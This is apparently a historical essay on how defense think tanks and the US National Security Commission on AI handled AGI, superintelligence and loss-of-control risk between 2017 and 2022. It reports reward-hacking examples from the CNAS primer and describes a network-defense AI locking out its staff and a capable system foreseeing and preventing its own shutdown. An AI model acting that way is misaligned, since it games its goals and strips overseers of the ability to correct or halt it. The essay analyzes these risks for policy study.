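This forecast is similar to the one that the Congressional Research Service gave Congress in 2018. Mid-century was about 33 years away, and "many decades" is a fair description of that. But the Dutch authors concluded that the date was a reason to start thinking, because it fell "within the time horizon of current long-term defense planning".

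The study advised small countries not to compete with the United States and China in military AI, because they could buy the results later, and to look for opportunities in the wider ecosystem. In the grid's box for superintelligence and that ecosystem, it listed "existential challenges and opportunities" and called for a "fundamental rethink of defense". It also suggested that small countries might get better value for money as they moved toward that corner of the grid, which is odd given the existential challenges it described there. Still, the grid included superintelligence as something for defense ministries to plan for and gave a rough date for it.

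An analyst could take superintelligence seriously and still treat AI mainly as an arms race. Andries Broersma, a Dutch marine major, did so in *Artificial Intelligence Underestimated* (2020), his master's thesis at the US Marine Corps staff college. In the preface, he said that he expected superintelligence this century and that a safe AI future got too little attention. He then sorted possible futures for 2030 by whether China or the United States led in AI, how much AI changed military power, and how much unemployment it caused, but not by whether people would remain in control of the AI. The omission is partly excusable because he looked only as far as 2030, but his main warning was that America might lose its lead.

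### RAND's workshops on nuclear war

RAND took up a narrower problem, whether AI could make nuclear war more likely by 2040. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn 2018) was based on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017. Sixteen people attended in Santa Monica, nineteen in San Francisco and fifteen in Arlington, Virginia. They included nuclear-weapons experts, AI researchers and officials from the Army, the Pentagon and the State Department. No government client ordered the work. RAND paid for it with donations and its own income, the kind of money it keeps for research that clients do not request.

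The first of the paper's two main examples was mobile missile launchers. Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on vehicles so that an enemy can't destroy them all in a surprise attack. If AI helped the United States find the vehicles, this protection would weaken.

Finding mobile launchers would not be enough to destroy them, because they can move again while a missile is in flight. Using a model, RAND estimated that with a flight time of ten minutes, covering a single launcher would take three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones. One or two accurate cruise missiles fired from close by could do it. So the attack would remain difficult even with excellent AI.

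However, Geist and Lohn argued that a system for finding missile launchers could be dangerous even if it didn't work. If Russia believed the United States could find its launchers, it might fire first in a crisis for fear of losing them. They thought a "nearly effective" capability might be even more dangerous than one that worked.

The other example was an AI that advises leaders during a nuclear crisis. The authors thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 such a system could play parts of a war game better than people, after which commanders would probably trust it as much as a human adviser. But it would have no real data to learn from, since there has never been a nuclear exchange. An enemy might also corrupt its training data, or find a pattern of launches that it would mistake for something harmless.

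Superintelligence came into the workshops as one of several possible futures. Others were a plateau in progress and two routes to a machine that beats people at many tasks but still makes mistakes, one sudden and one gradual. Geist and Lohn sorted the experts' opinions into three groups:

| Group | AI that is powerful but fallible | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Complacents | Would lack the data to upset the nuclear balance | Unlikely, but probably safer than humans |
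| Alarmists | Would frighten adversaries even if it barely worked, and might fail in use | Inevitable eventually, and likely to destroy humanity |
| Subversionists | Enemies could make it fail, which might be stabilizing or disastrous | Would resist both sabotage and human control |

The paper then set superintelligence aside as having "only limited relevance" to nuclear warfare. It argued that a benevolent superintelligence would save humanity from nuclear war and that a hostile one would have many ways to cause extinction besides nuclear strikes, so nuclear strategy would hardly matter in either case.

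This is a good argument about a world in which a superintelligence already exists, but it doesn't cover the years before one is built. If Moscow came to believe that an American laboratory was about to build a machine that would give the United States a permanent advantage, it would have even more reason to strike early than if it feared for its missile launchers. The paper itself holds that perceptions matter as much as capabilities, so this could happen even if the machine never worked. Nuclear strategists were better qualified than almost anyone to study that problem. RAND eventually returned to it in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House and RAND with papers on whether the ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous one and on what AGI would do to the nuclear balance.

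The paper's conclusion was also more dismissive than the rest of the paper. It says that the experts, "dismissing the Hollywood nightmare" of malevolent AIs that destroy humanity with nuclear weapons, worried about more mundane issues. But a table in the paper describes the Alarmists as believing that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, and the paper concedes that nobody could rigorously justify one school of thought about AI progress over another. It also reports that many people thought superintelligence deserved attention, even if it was unlikely, because the stakes were extreme.

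The body of the paper legitimately limits its scope, but the conclusion sounds like a rejection of the topics it leaves out. The version that reached the public was closer to the conclusion. A 2018 World Economic Forum article about the paper told readers not to worry about "the killer robots of Hollywood blockbusters".

Geist and Lohn recommended that the nuclear powers begin talks that included technology experts as well as diplomats and officers. They also suggested verifiable agreements not to station certain weapons near another country's launchers. Most people at the last workshop doubted that arms control could apply to AI itself, and some thought it would require measures as extreme as interning AI researchers. But in San Francisco, a few AI researchers had pointed out that only a limited number of factories made the necessary chips, so a control regime might be possible. In October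 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, though to hold back China's military rather than to keep AI under human control.

### Danzig on superiority and safety

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, made the most direct attack on the assumption that leading in a technology means controlling it. In his CNAS report *Technology Roulette* (2018), he considered AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems together and asked whether the American military's pursuit of technological superiority would make the country safer. His answer drew mainly on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks.

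The argument runs as follows:

1. The usual case for superiority is that it deters enemies. But deterrence only works on someone who is deciding whether to attack. It "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence", as Danzig put it.
2. The new technologies are complex, opaque, novel and interactive. The most reasonable expectation is that they will produce accidents, emergent effects (results that no one designed, which arise when systems interact) and sabotage.
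3. Inventions spread. Other countries soon acquire them, often with lower safety standards and less money for safety, and each new user adds to the number of possible interactions.
4. So progress toward superiority should be expected to increase the risk of losing control.
5. Nobody can reliably estimate this risk, and there is no apparent way to eliminate it or even stop it from growing.

Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018) includes the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test accident among its cases. The bomb's designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The accident happened because the people in charge did not understand what they had built, even though they faced no enemy and could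 still give orders.

The CNAS primer of the following month gives a harmless example of emergent effects. In 2011, two automated pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until a biology textbook cost $23,698,655.93. Neither program was broken, and testing either one alone might not have revealed the problem. Two countries' cyberwarfare systems could get into a similar spiral, possibly too fast for anyone to intervene.

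Danzig also criticized the standard official reassurance that a person will always be "in the loop" before a machine uses lethal force. He judged the benefit of this safeguard to be "little and declining", since a person who knows only what the machine reports can't check it. He said in the same Breaking Defense article that designers should recognize that "we can't rely on the human as much as we'd like to think".

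The best-known counterexample comes from 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than a handful of missiles. The human in the loop was extremely valuable in that case, but Petrov could overrule the system because he knew something about nuclear war that did not come from it. Danzig's argument suggests that such independent knowledge will become scarcer as machines take over more of the analysis, so "declining" is easier to defend than "little" as a description of the human's value.

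Because he expected accidents to happen, he recommended that the military shift some of its effort from preparing for enemies to planning for mistakes. He also wanted it to design systems that fail less badly and recover more easily, since the insecurity of computer networks had shown that restoring control is difficult, or perhaps impossible, once a country depends on a technology. His most demanding recommendation was that the United States help its opponents avoid accidents too, through shared reporting, common contingency plans, norms and treaties, because a pathogen or an AI system that escaped in another country could also endanger the United States.

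Danzig predicted that the security establishment "will lose control of what it creates" "on a number of occasions and in a number of ways", and that it would clean up and carry on each time. His language can sound like Bostrom's, but Bostrom was describing a loss of control that could be permanent. Resilient recovery works very well for accidents like Castle Bravo, but not for a superintelligence that people cannot correct, because nobody would be in a position to recover. Danzig treated malevolent machines as a minor part of his subject, and told Breaking Defense that "error is as important as malevolence". The disaster in Bostrom's argument also results from error, since the makers of the pi-calculating machine give it the wrong goal and discover this too late.

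Even so, an official who accepted Danzig's argument would have found little to object to in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Danzig also presented his argument to people with budgets. At the launch in June 2018, CNAS put him on a panel with a program manager from IARPA, the director of a research office at DARPA, the Pentagon's main agency for advanced research, and James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

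### What the CNAS primer took from AI safety research

Paul Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz wrote the CNAS primer to explain AI to policymakers. It appeared twenty days after Danzig's report. In the preface, Robert Work treated fears of intelligent machines as a product of film and fiction. The chapters on safety are much better. They accurately explain some of the central ideas of alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend.

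Scharre and Horowitz started from the fact that a learning system adjusts its behavior to do better at a goal. If the designers specify the goal badly, this can go wrong in two ways.

One problem the primer describes is harmful side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter. That example comes from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, then at Google, and other researchers. The other problem is reward hacking, in which a system meets its goal as stated but not as intended. A program in a boat-racing game scored more points by circling through targets that kept reappearing than by finishing the race. Simulated creatures that were supposed to learn to move learned clever ways of falling over. A program that developed its own combat rules for a naval strategy game gave the top score to a rule that took credit for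 the work of other rules.

The paper then applied both ideas to national security. A program that defends a network against malicious software might learn that people are a major source of it and lock them out, or it might take a computer offline so that nothing could infect it.

These two examples come very close to Bostrom's argument. The machine has a goal that any official would approve of, and it shuts people out because they are in the way. The only step missing from the primer is to consider what would happen if such a program were much more capable. A weak program locks the staff out until someone switches it off, but a more capable one might foresee this and would have a reason to prevent it, since it cannot protect the network once it is off.

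The primer contained all the material for that question. It defined intelligence as skill at achieving goals in a wide range of environments. On that definition, a more intelligent system with a badly specified goal would be better at achieving the wrong thing. The primer also reported evidence that AI was becoming more general. In February 2018, DeepMind had trained one system to do 30 tasks in a simulated environment, and learning some of the tasks had helped it with others. This was a modest version of transfer learning, one of the milestones the National Science and Technology Council had asked officials to watch for.

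In their closing pages, Scharre and Horowitz named progress toward more general-purpose systems and progress on unsolved safety problems as two key variables for the future of AI. They warned that a world in which performance outpaced safety "could be quite hazardous" if nations raced to use unsafe systems. But the hazards they named were accidents and sabotage, and they did not say what the safety problems would look like in a general system.

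The primer omitted instrumental convergence, Bostrom's claim in the superintelligence debate that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. Without that idea, reward hacking looks like a quality-control problem that better testing and a watchful operator can handle. The primer recommended both, saying that human supervisors "can step in to halt" a system that begins to fail. This advice is sound for a system that has no reason to avoid being halted. It is also hard to reconcile with Danzig's doubts about human supervisors, which the same think tank had published less than three weeks earlier.

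Scharre and Horowitz had a respectable precedent for stopping where they did. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had argued that accidents could be discussed without invoking superintelligence, and it deliberately used practical examples. This made the subject acceptable to engineers who disliked speculation. Scharre and Horowitz's primer presented the subject to policymakers in the same way. It explained failures such as a boat driving in circles, but not why some of the people who study such failures thought they could end in catastrophe.

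Scharre knew the argument about superintelligence. His book *Army of None*, published in the spring of 2018, is mostly about autonomous weapons, but it has a chapter on more advanced AI that takes its title from Musk's phrase about summoning the demon. The chapter fairly explains the intelligence explosion and Bostrom's concerns to general readers, along with the views of researchers who thought the danger remote or exaggerated. In shorter pieces for policymakers, Scharre left the argument out or, as in his 2019 essay *Killer Apps*, dismissed it as a robot uprising. He may have judged that officials would stop reading if he brought up superintelligence. If so, he was probably right about many of them, but it meant that the people best placed to act on the argument were the least likely to get it from him.

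### What happened to the recommendations

CSET resembled the research institute Allen and Chan wanted. It focuses on the security effects of emerging technologies, according to *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang 2021). But a foundation, not the government, paid for it. The government had created RAND to get answers about the new weapons of its day, and it did not yet want answers about AI badly enough to create a similar institute.

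The primer's call for more spending on AI safety was partly met, mainly for threats from adversaries. In 2019 DARPA started a program to defend machine-learning systems against deceptive inputs, and IARPA started one to detect hidden sabotage in trained models. Both addressed problems that these studies had described, though the agencies may well have acted for their own reasons. Sabotage fits easily into a defense budget because it has a culprit, but it is harder to say which office should deal with a system that correctly pursues a badly chosen goal, since no enemy is involved.

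Danzig's most demanding proposal, cooperation with opponents, made the least progress. The clearest result came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was worthwhile, but it relies on having a human in the loop, the safeguard Danzig had trusted least. Much the same doubt led to a 2025 study by NTI, a nuclear-security organization that interviewed 32 experts. Its advisers worried that a human in the loop might be necessary but not sufficient, because AI could corrupt the information that person relies on.

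The studies made hardly any recommendations on superintelligence that officials could adopt. The Belfer study called the threat plausible, the Hague Centre asked for a rethink, and RAND set the matter aside. None gave officials a specific task, such as finding out which laboratories were trying to build general AI and what those laboratories would do if they succeeded.

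## 2018 to 2021: The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

In August 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which could have given officials such a task. It had more than two years, a professional staff, and access to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the companies building AI. The commissioners defined AGI in 2019, and in a January 2021 draft they urged the United States to work toward it, but they did not discuss whether people could control it.

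### The mandate and the commissioners

The law required the commission to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defense. According to NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019), Congress also told the commission to cover competitiveness, technological advantage, international cooperation, investment, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics, data standards and the future evolution of AI. The clause on risk, quoted in The Cipher Brief, is about military uses of AI and mentions escalation and the law of war.

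Members of Congress chose twelve of the fifteen commissioners, the Defense Department two and the Commerce Department one, according to HSToday. They came from four main backgrounds:

- Technology companies: Eric Schmidt, the chairman, who had run Google; Safra Catz of Oracle; Andrew Jassy of Amazon; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Andrew Moore of Google.
- Government: Robert Work, the vice chairman and former deputy secretary of defense; Mignon Clyburn, a former communications regulator; and Katharina McFarland, a former Pentagon acquisition official.
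- In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that invests for the intelligence agencies: Chris Darby, who ran it, and Gilman Louie, who had founded it.
- Research: Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory; Kenneth Ford and William Mark, who led research institutes; José-Marie Griffiths, a university president; and Jason Matheny, the director of CSET.

Some of them had encountered the question of superintelligence before. Schmidt was the forecaster whose "movie death scenario" a reporter brought up at the 2018 CNAS briefing. Work had written the preface that traced fears of intelligent machines to films. Matheny had sponsored the Belfer Center study that called superintelligence a plausible threat to humanity, and in 2007 he published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction.

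The commission began work in March 2019 and at first met in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, sued to open its records and meetings, and federal judges ruled largely in the group's favor. The commission then held plenary sessions in public and posted about 700 pages of drafts for comment, according to NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report.

| Date | Event |
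|---|---|
| March 2019 | The commission starts work |
| November 2019 | Interim report to Congress |
| March 2020 | First set of quarterly recommendations |
| May 2020 | Call for public comments, and the first of several papers on AI and the pandemic |
| September 2020 | Hearing before a House subcommittee; three groups that study catastrophic risk send a joint comment |
| January 2021 | Draft of the final report |
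| 1 March 2021 | The commissioners approve the final report |
| October 2021 | The commission closes |

The House Armed Services Committee (2021) later published the September hearing on the commission's recommendations. The final vote was unanimous, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021), although VentureBeat reported that Horvitz and Moore abstained on two chapters, about the foundations of future defense and speeding up innovation. When the commission closed, Schmidt continued its work through a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project.

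### AGI as a goal

The interim report described AGI as the goal of building systems that can do all the intellectual tasks people can. The commissioners wrote that its arrival date was "widely debated", and that machines were still far worse than people at common sense and at applying what they had learned in one task to another. "Rather than focusing on AGI in the near term," they would deal responsibly with narrow systems. The passage's heading, "The Foreseeable Future", indicates that narrow AI was the kind they expected to matter.

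This was the argument from narrowness again, in a milder form than the one the Congressional Research Service gave Congress that same month. The commissioners said only that people disagreed about when AGI would come, not that it was many decades away. They did not explain why that disagreement should exclude AGI from the work of a commission whose mandate included the future evolution of AI.

NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) goes further in a paragraph headed "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". It describes AGI as the goal of extending AI "beyond narrow, vertical wedges of expertise", and reports a debate over whether AGI would take specific breakthroughs or come from gradually widening the range of machines' skills. Either way, according to the report, it would require significant progress in several areas of research, including reasoning and new ways of learning. The report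 says that more general methods, if achieved, would have "an enormous impact economically, socially, and in terms of security".

The paragraph ends with a forecast that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but also a recommendation that the United States "should not shy away" from studying and working toward systems with more human-like capabilities.

The forecast has no source. The paragraph's only footnote supports a different sentence, about existing efforts to build general AI, and cites two online lists of companies, one called "Top 4 AI companies leading in the race towards Artificial General Intelligence". The commissioners gave a confident date for further advances in the generality of AI, though two pages earlier they had warned that forecasting AI was difficult. Their example was language software that could write text almost indistinguishable from a person's,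 a large advance in generality that few people, including experts, would have predicted five years before.

The published version, NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, is a chapter of the final report. It keeps the heading, the warning about forecasts, and the opening sentence, according to which AI so far had "narrow and deep competencies" fundamentally different from a person's.

In the draft paragraph, the commissioners expected AGI to have an enormous effect on security but never considered that part of this effect might come from the machine itself. They did not call that danger false or concede that it might exist, so they neither rejected nor deferred it, and the paragraph fits none of the usual ways of setting the risk aside. The National Science and Technology Council and JASON had at least discussed the danger before setting it aside. Four years after JASON's study, the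 commissioners were more favorable to building AGI than JASON had been, and they wrote less about what might go wrong.

### Did loss of control or extinction appear anywhere?

In the interim report, the commissioners wrote that AI, as a general-purpose technology, could lead to outcomes ranging from benign to, "potentially, existentially threatening". Read alone, the last phrase might refer to human extinction, and nothing else in the report comes as close. But the examples that follow could threaten a democracy's existence, not the survival of the species. They are facial recognition, which an authoritarian government can use for repression, and faked videos, which can slander people or disrupt an election.

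The same report lists eight threats: the loss of America's military advantage, nuclear instability, the spread of AI to criminals and terrorists, disinformation, surveillance, faster cyberattacks, attacks on AI systems, and accidents. The commissioners wrote that threats could come from an adversary's use of AI or from using a system without safeguards, "irrespective of who wields the technology". Bostrom's scenario would fit easily in the second category, since his machine is dangerous to whoever builds it. The entry on accidents warns that several AI systems might interact with "unpredictable and catastrophic outcomes". It lists brittleness, excessive reliance on machines, and countries lowering their standards to deploy AI sooner as causes, but does not include a capable system pursuing the wrong goal.

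The final report's chapter on autonomous weapons uses the words "loss of control" in a recommendation to fund research on technical safeguards. The Pentagon and the Energy Department would look for ways to stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming a weapon, and might share them with Russia and China to prevent the spread, or loss of control, of certain autonomous weapons. As a precedent, the commissioners wrote that in the 1970s the United States gave the Soviet Union the technology for locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without permission. Such locks help against a thief or a rogue officer, but a machine that resists its rightful owner is a different problem because it can act without the owner's permission.

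NSCAI's overview, *The Final Report*, summarizes all sixteen chapters of the 756-page report without mentioning AGI, superintelligence or extinction. Only a search of the full text could confirm that the report never mentions them, but the commissioners did not consider the subject important enough for a chapter, though they gave one each to intellectual property and microelectronics.

### Autonomous weapons

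The commission's main treatment of danger is NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The commissioners reached four judgments:

- Autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war if a human authorizes their use and the designers have built and tested them properly.
- The Pentagon's existing procedures are capable of ensuring that American weapons are safe and reliable.
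- There is little evidence that competitors have equally strict procedures.
- The United States should not support a global ban.

Once somebody had authorized a strike on a target or group of targets, the commission was willing to let the machine carry it out without a person approving every step. How often the machine should check with a person would depend on its surroundings. A weapon that spends a long time in a city, where conditions change quickly, might need authorization more often than one underwater. This is more sensible than promising to keep a human in the loop everywhere, since a person who approves every step at machine speed isn't really judging anything. But the person authorizing a strike still depends on the machine for information, which was Danzig's complaint.

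The commissioners opposed a ban on autonomous weapons mainly because they thought compliance could not be verified. Countries could not show whether a weapon was autonomous without letting foreign inspectors see its code, which they would not allow. The commissioners also expected Russia and China to sign a treaty and ignore it. Both points are reasonable, and both would apply to a treaty on AGI. The commissioners did recommend research on how to verify future agreements, for example by having weapons keep tamper-proof records for inspectors to sample. That work might also have helped to control more advanced AI.

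In their strongest recommendation, the commissioners urged the United States to declare publicly that only humans could authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. They acknowledged that nobody could verify such promises, but thought the promises would still help, because a country that believed its rivals were not automating their launch systems would have less reason to automate its own.

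They described what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, but mistakenly called it "a classic prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building the system whatever the other does, so a promise that nobody can check is worthless. Such promises can work in an assurance game because each side wants to keep its own. A race to build AGI might also be an assurance game if both governments believed that an uncontrolled machine would kill their own citizens along with everyone else. Whether they believe this therefore affects what diplomacy can achieve, and an official commission could have helped to settle the question.

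The United States made the nuclear statement in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The commissioners also proposed talks with China about AI and crises, and an agreement on encounters between autonomous military systems, modeled on the 1972 pact to keep American and Soviet warships from accidentally provoking each other. They also suggested "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop a system from escalating a conflict beyond a certain point until a person intervened. These were serious proposals for reducing the risk of war, and they might also have reduced the risk from AGI, though nobody intended that. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, anything that lowers enmity also makes careless development less likely.

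### Justified confidence

NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* covered safety more generally. It took the term "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard, under which people should have good grounds for confidence in a system before they depend on it, and stronger grounds the more they depend on it. An official has to decide "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence."

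The commissioners acknowledged that AI systems were brittle near the limits of their competence, and that it was hard to tell in advance where those limits were. Agencies had no common measures of whether a system would perform as intended. The government would need "an entirely new type" of testing, because methods designed for older equipment were inadequate. The commissioners recommended more research on AI security, robustness and interpretability (people's ability to understand how a system reaches its results). They also wanted systems that monitor their own components, aggressive stress tests, a senior official for responsible AI in every important agency, and ways for employees to report irresponsible development.

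This seems to conflict with the judgment that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure safe and reliable weapons. The two are compatible if the procedures are understood as a way to block weapons. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, and they can refuse if nobody knows how to test it. In that case, existing procedures could keep unsafe weapons out of service, but they could not yet show that an advanced weapon was safe. The commissioners expected wartime competition to pressure states to deploy untested systems, and officials would find it hardest to refuse under that pressure.

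The commissioners' standard would be extremely demanding if applied to superintelligence. People would depend on such a machine more than on any weapon, so they would need stronger grounds for trusting it than anyone has ever had for trusting software. Tests alone could not provide those grounds, because Bostrom's pi-calculating machine would pass the tests too. Interpretability research might help, because researchers look for evidence inside the system instead of relying on its behavior. The commissioners recommended this research for reasons other than superintelligence, but people worried about superintelligence could support that recommendation more readily than most of the report.

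The commission said reliability mattered because it affected adoption. If AI systems failed too often, it wrote, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them, Congress would not fund them and the public would not support them. This is true of tools such as baggage scanners, but the more worrying case is a system that works so well that everybody adopts it before anyone understands it.

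### The money and the deadlines

In 2019 the NSCAI commissioners compared themselves to Americans of the late nineteenth century trying to predict the effects of electricity. By January 2021 they were calling AI "a very different kind" of general-purpose technology. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* opens with the statement that "no comfortable historical reference captures the impact" of AI on national security, and in it the commissioners rejected even the comparison to electricity. They had dropped the analogy that had done so much to make AI look safe, but they did not ask whether the lack of a precedent was itself a reason for caution.

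The commissioners recommended moving faster and spending more. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) and VentureBeat reported most of the dates and sums below.

| Recommendation | Date or target | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Make the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies "AI-ready" | 2025 | Defense One |
| Raise federal spending on AI research outside defense | $32 billion a year by 2026 | VentureBeat |
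| Fully automate many intelligence tasks | By 2030 | VentureBeat |
| Stay ahead of potential adversaries in microchips | At least two generations | NSCAI |
| Create a White House body to plan technological competition | No date in the overview | NSCAI |

The increase in research money would have been large. According to the interim report, the National Science Foundation spent $165 million on core AI research in 2018 and had to turn down well-rated proposals worth another $185 million.

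In the draft, the commissioners summed up their attitude to speed with a basketball coach's advice to "be quick, but don't hurry". They acknowledged that hurrying could be dangerous, mostly because the public might lose confidence in AI. But they wrote that delay would "push all of the risk onto the next generation of Americans", who might have to fight a modern enemy with old equipment. This clearly frames AI as an arms race, because "all of the risk" leaves out any risk from AI development itself.

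### One sentence from the catastrophe specialists

The commissioners did hear from people who worried about AGI. In September 2020, three organizations answered their call for comments with a fifteen-page letter, *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020). All three had strong reasons to raise the risk of extinction. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute studies threats to civilization, the Future of Life Institute had organized the open letters of 2015, and Stuart Russell had founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley to work on keeping advanced machines under control.

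They gave AGI one sentence, on page 13, at the end of a recommendation that intelligence agencies pay more attention to emerging technology in their long-range forecasts. They wrote that the possible arrival of AGI "in coming years or decades" "warrants particular attention, given its tremendous risk and uncertainty". The footnote cites a 2018 article in *The Atlantic* by Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state. It does not cite Bostrom, or Russell's own book on the subject.

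The rest of the letter covers other subjects, with a long paragraph each on infectious disease and climate change. The groups asked for a senior official on the National Security Council to coordinate AI policy, an executive order on autonomous weapons, hotlines to stop accidental conflicts, and talks on AI safety with competitors as well as allies. They argued that competition between great powers "cannot be the sole focus" of security thinking about AI.

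These pages contain parts of the superintelligence argument. The groups listed "misalignment between AI objective functions and human goals" among the possible causes of failure in systems such as power grids and nuclear command. They wanted Pentagon testers to account for "low-likelihood, high-impact failures". To support the claim that deploying AI too early could compromise safety, they cited the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, and they quoted Danzig on accidents. A commissioner could have put the argument together by following the footnotes, but very few people follow the footnotes in a public comment.

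Tactical restraint is a likely explanation, because the letter was carefully fitted to its audience. It praised the commission's pandemic papers, quoted its interim report and presented nearly every request as a way to protect American security. Kissinger was a shrewd authority to cite, because he had no connection with science fiction or AI safety groups and had written an article on AI with Schmidt the year before. The Kissinger piece cited in the letter is mostly about what happens to human reasoning when machines reach conclusions that nobody can explain, so it was weak support for a claim about the risks of AGI and better evidence that a respectable person was worried.

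The three organizations do not seem to have explained the choice publicly. The closest thing to an explanation is the advice Seth Baum, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's director, gave in 2018 that it was often wise to emphasize near-term AI. The choice may also have been less calculated. The organizations wrote during a pandemic that had killed more than 200,000 Americans, and they may simply have thought their nearer concerns were more urgent or easier to act on. Organizations drafting together also tend to keep what all of them can support.

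If the authors were being tactical, it isn't clear that it worked. They may have gained a hearing for their other proposals, and the commissioners later recommended talks with China, though they could have reached that idea without help. But the January draft, written a few months later, described AGI as a long-term goal and did not mention a "tremendous risk". An official who compared the letter's single sentence on AGI with its paragraphs on flooding at military bases could reasonably have concluded that even the specialists did not think AGI mattered much. The letter's brevity on the subject also makes it harder to blame the commissioners for not knowing an argument that its best-informed advocates had barely made to them.

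### What the critics objected to

Most published criticism of the final report was about weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* noted that the commissioners had ruled out any binding ban, and contrasted their confidence with the view of human rights and arms control groups that fully autonomous weapons could not be trusted to obey the laws of war. A contributor to Just Security thought the commissioners should have examined more closely how unpredictable weapons would affect civilians. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, so a rule that depends on the user's judgment may have little to apply to.

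In an essay for the AI Now Institute, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, attacked the commission's premises, including the idea that American security requires dominance in AI. She was also skeptical of the claims people make for the technology. Her skepticism is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's worry, although both would lead a government to slow down.

People closer to the superintelligence debate also discussed the weapons chapter. In a panel that CNAS (2021) published that week, Paul Scharre began by asking Helen Toner of CSET for her view of the commission's advice on "mitigating strategic risks associated with AI-enabled weapon systems". The question was natural because the commissioners had made weapons the subject of their chapter on risk, which also largely determined what their critics would argue about. The brief 2020 comment letter, sent before the final report, remains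 the clearest case of outsiders raising the risks of AGI with the commission.

### Why the commissioners left the danger out

The law left the commission room to consider AGI, although Congress told it to "advance" AI and the clause on risk was about military uses. Another clause, which the comment letter quoted, asked the commission to consider the evolution of AI and "appropriate mechanisms for managing such technology". The legal definition of AI included systems "designed to think or act like a human", which covers AGI. The commissioners also interpreted their mandate broadly when they wanted to. They published a series of papers on pandemics, which their interim report had not treated as part of their work.

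The commission's membership is a more promising explanation. Five of the fifteen commissioners came from companies that sold AI or the computing power it runs on, and they had no commercial reason to describe their industry's goals as a threat to humanity. Most of the others had spent their careers on defense, intelligence or applied research. But Matheny knew the extinction argument as well as almost anyone in Washington, and Horvitz knew it too, though the two probably disagreed about whether it was right. In 2008 and 2009 Horvitz had organized a panel of AI researchers on the long-term future of the field, and in 2015 he told the BBC that he did not expect people to lose control of AI.

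That disagreement mattered because Schmidt wanted recommendations that all the commissioners would support. They had little to gain from a fight over a danger that some of them thought imaginary. A paragraph calling AGI distant, desirable and important is about as much as all fifteen could have signed without an argument. But the need for consensus did not rule out the subject. In 2019 the commissioners were cautious about autonomous weapons and wanted to hear from all sides before trying to agree, yet they still produced a full chapter on them. The comment letter had suggested that the commissioners publish separate findings on those weapons if they could not agree, and they could have done the same for AGI.

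The commissioners may also have sincerely believed, as many experts did, that AGI was too far away to worry about. Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that much remained to be learned about AI. The belief that AGI was distant could explain leaving it out altogether, but it doesn't explain why the commissioners included its benefits and left out its danger, since both were equally far away.

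I suspect that consensus and the contest with China together mostly explain how the commission treated superintelligence and extinction risk, but there is no record of the commissioners' private discussions that would settle the question.

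## 2019 to 2022: New funding, large language models and the think tanks' response

In January 2019, two months before the NSCAI began work, Open Philanthropy made the grant that launched CSET. Open Philanthropy was concerned about human extinction and wanted analysts to study the dangers of advanced AI. In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model that was hard to call narrow AI. When analysts did write about the dangers of advanced AI, they wrote mostly about accidents and disinformation.

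### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, counted AI among the global catastrophic risks it worked on. Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, had estimated in 2016 at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Muehlhauser (2019) announced the foundation's support for CSET in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. He had investigated the grant. He had also earlier run MIRI, so he knew the argument about superintelligence well.

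Yet Open Philanthropy did not mention superintelligence or extinction in its account of the grant. It wrote that some of the most important risks from advanced AI were "in the category of accidents or emergent effects", which are Danzig's terms. It agreed with Danzig that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make those risks much worse, and it had paid for outreach about his report. Accidents could include both an AI system escaping human control and killing everyone and a drone hitting the wrong building, so CSET could serve the grant's stated purpose without studying extinction.

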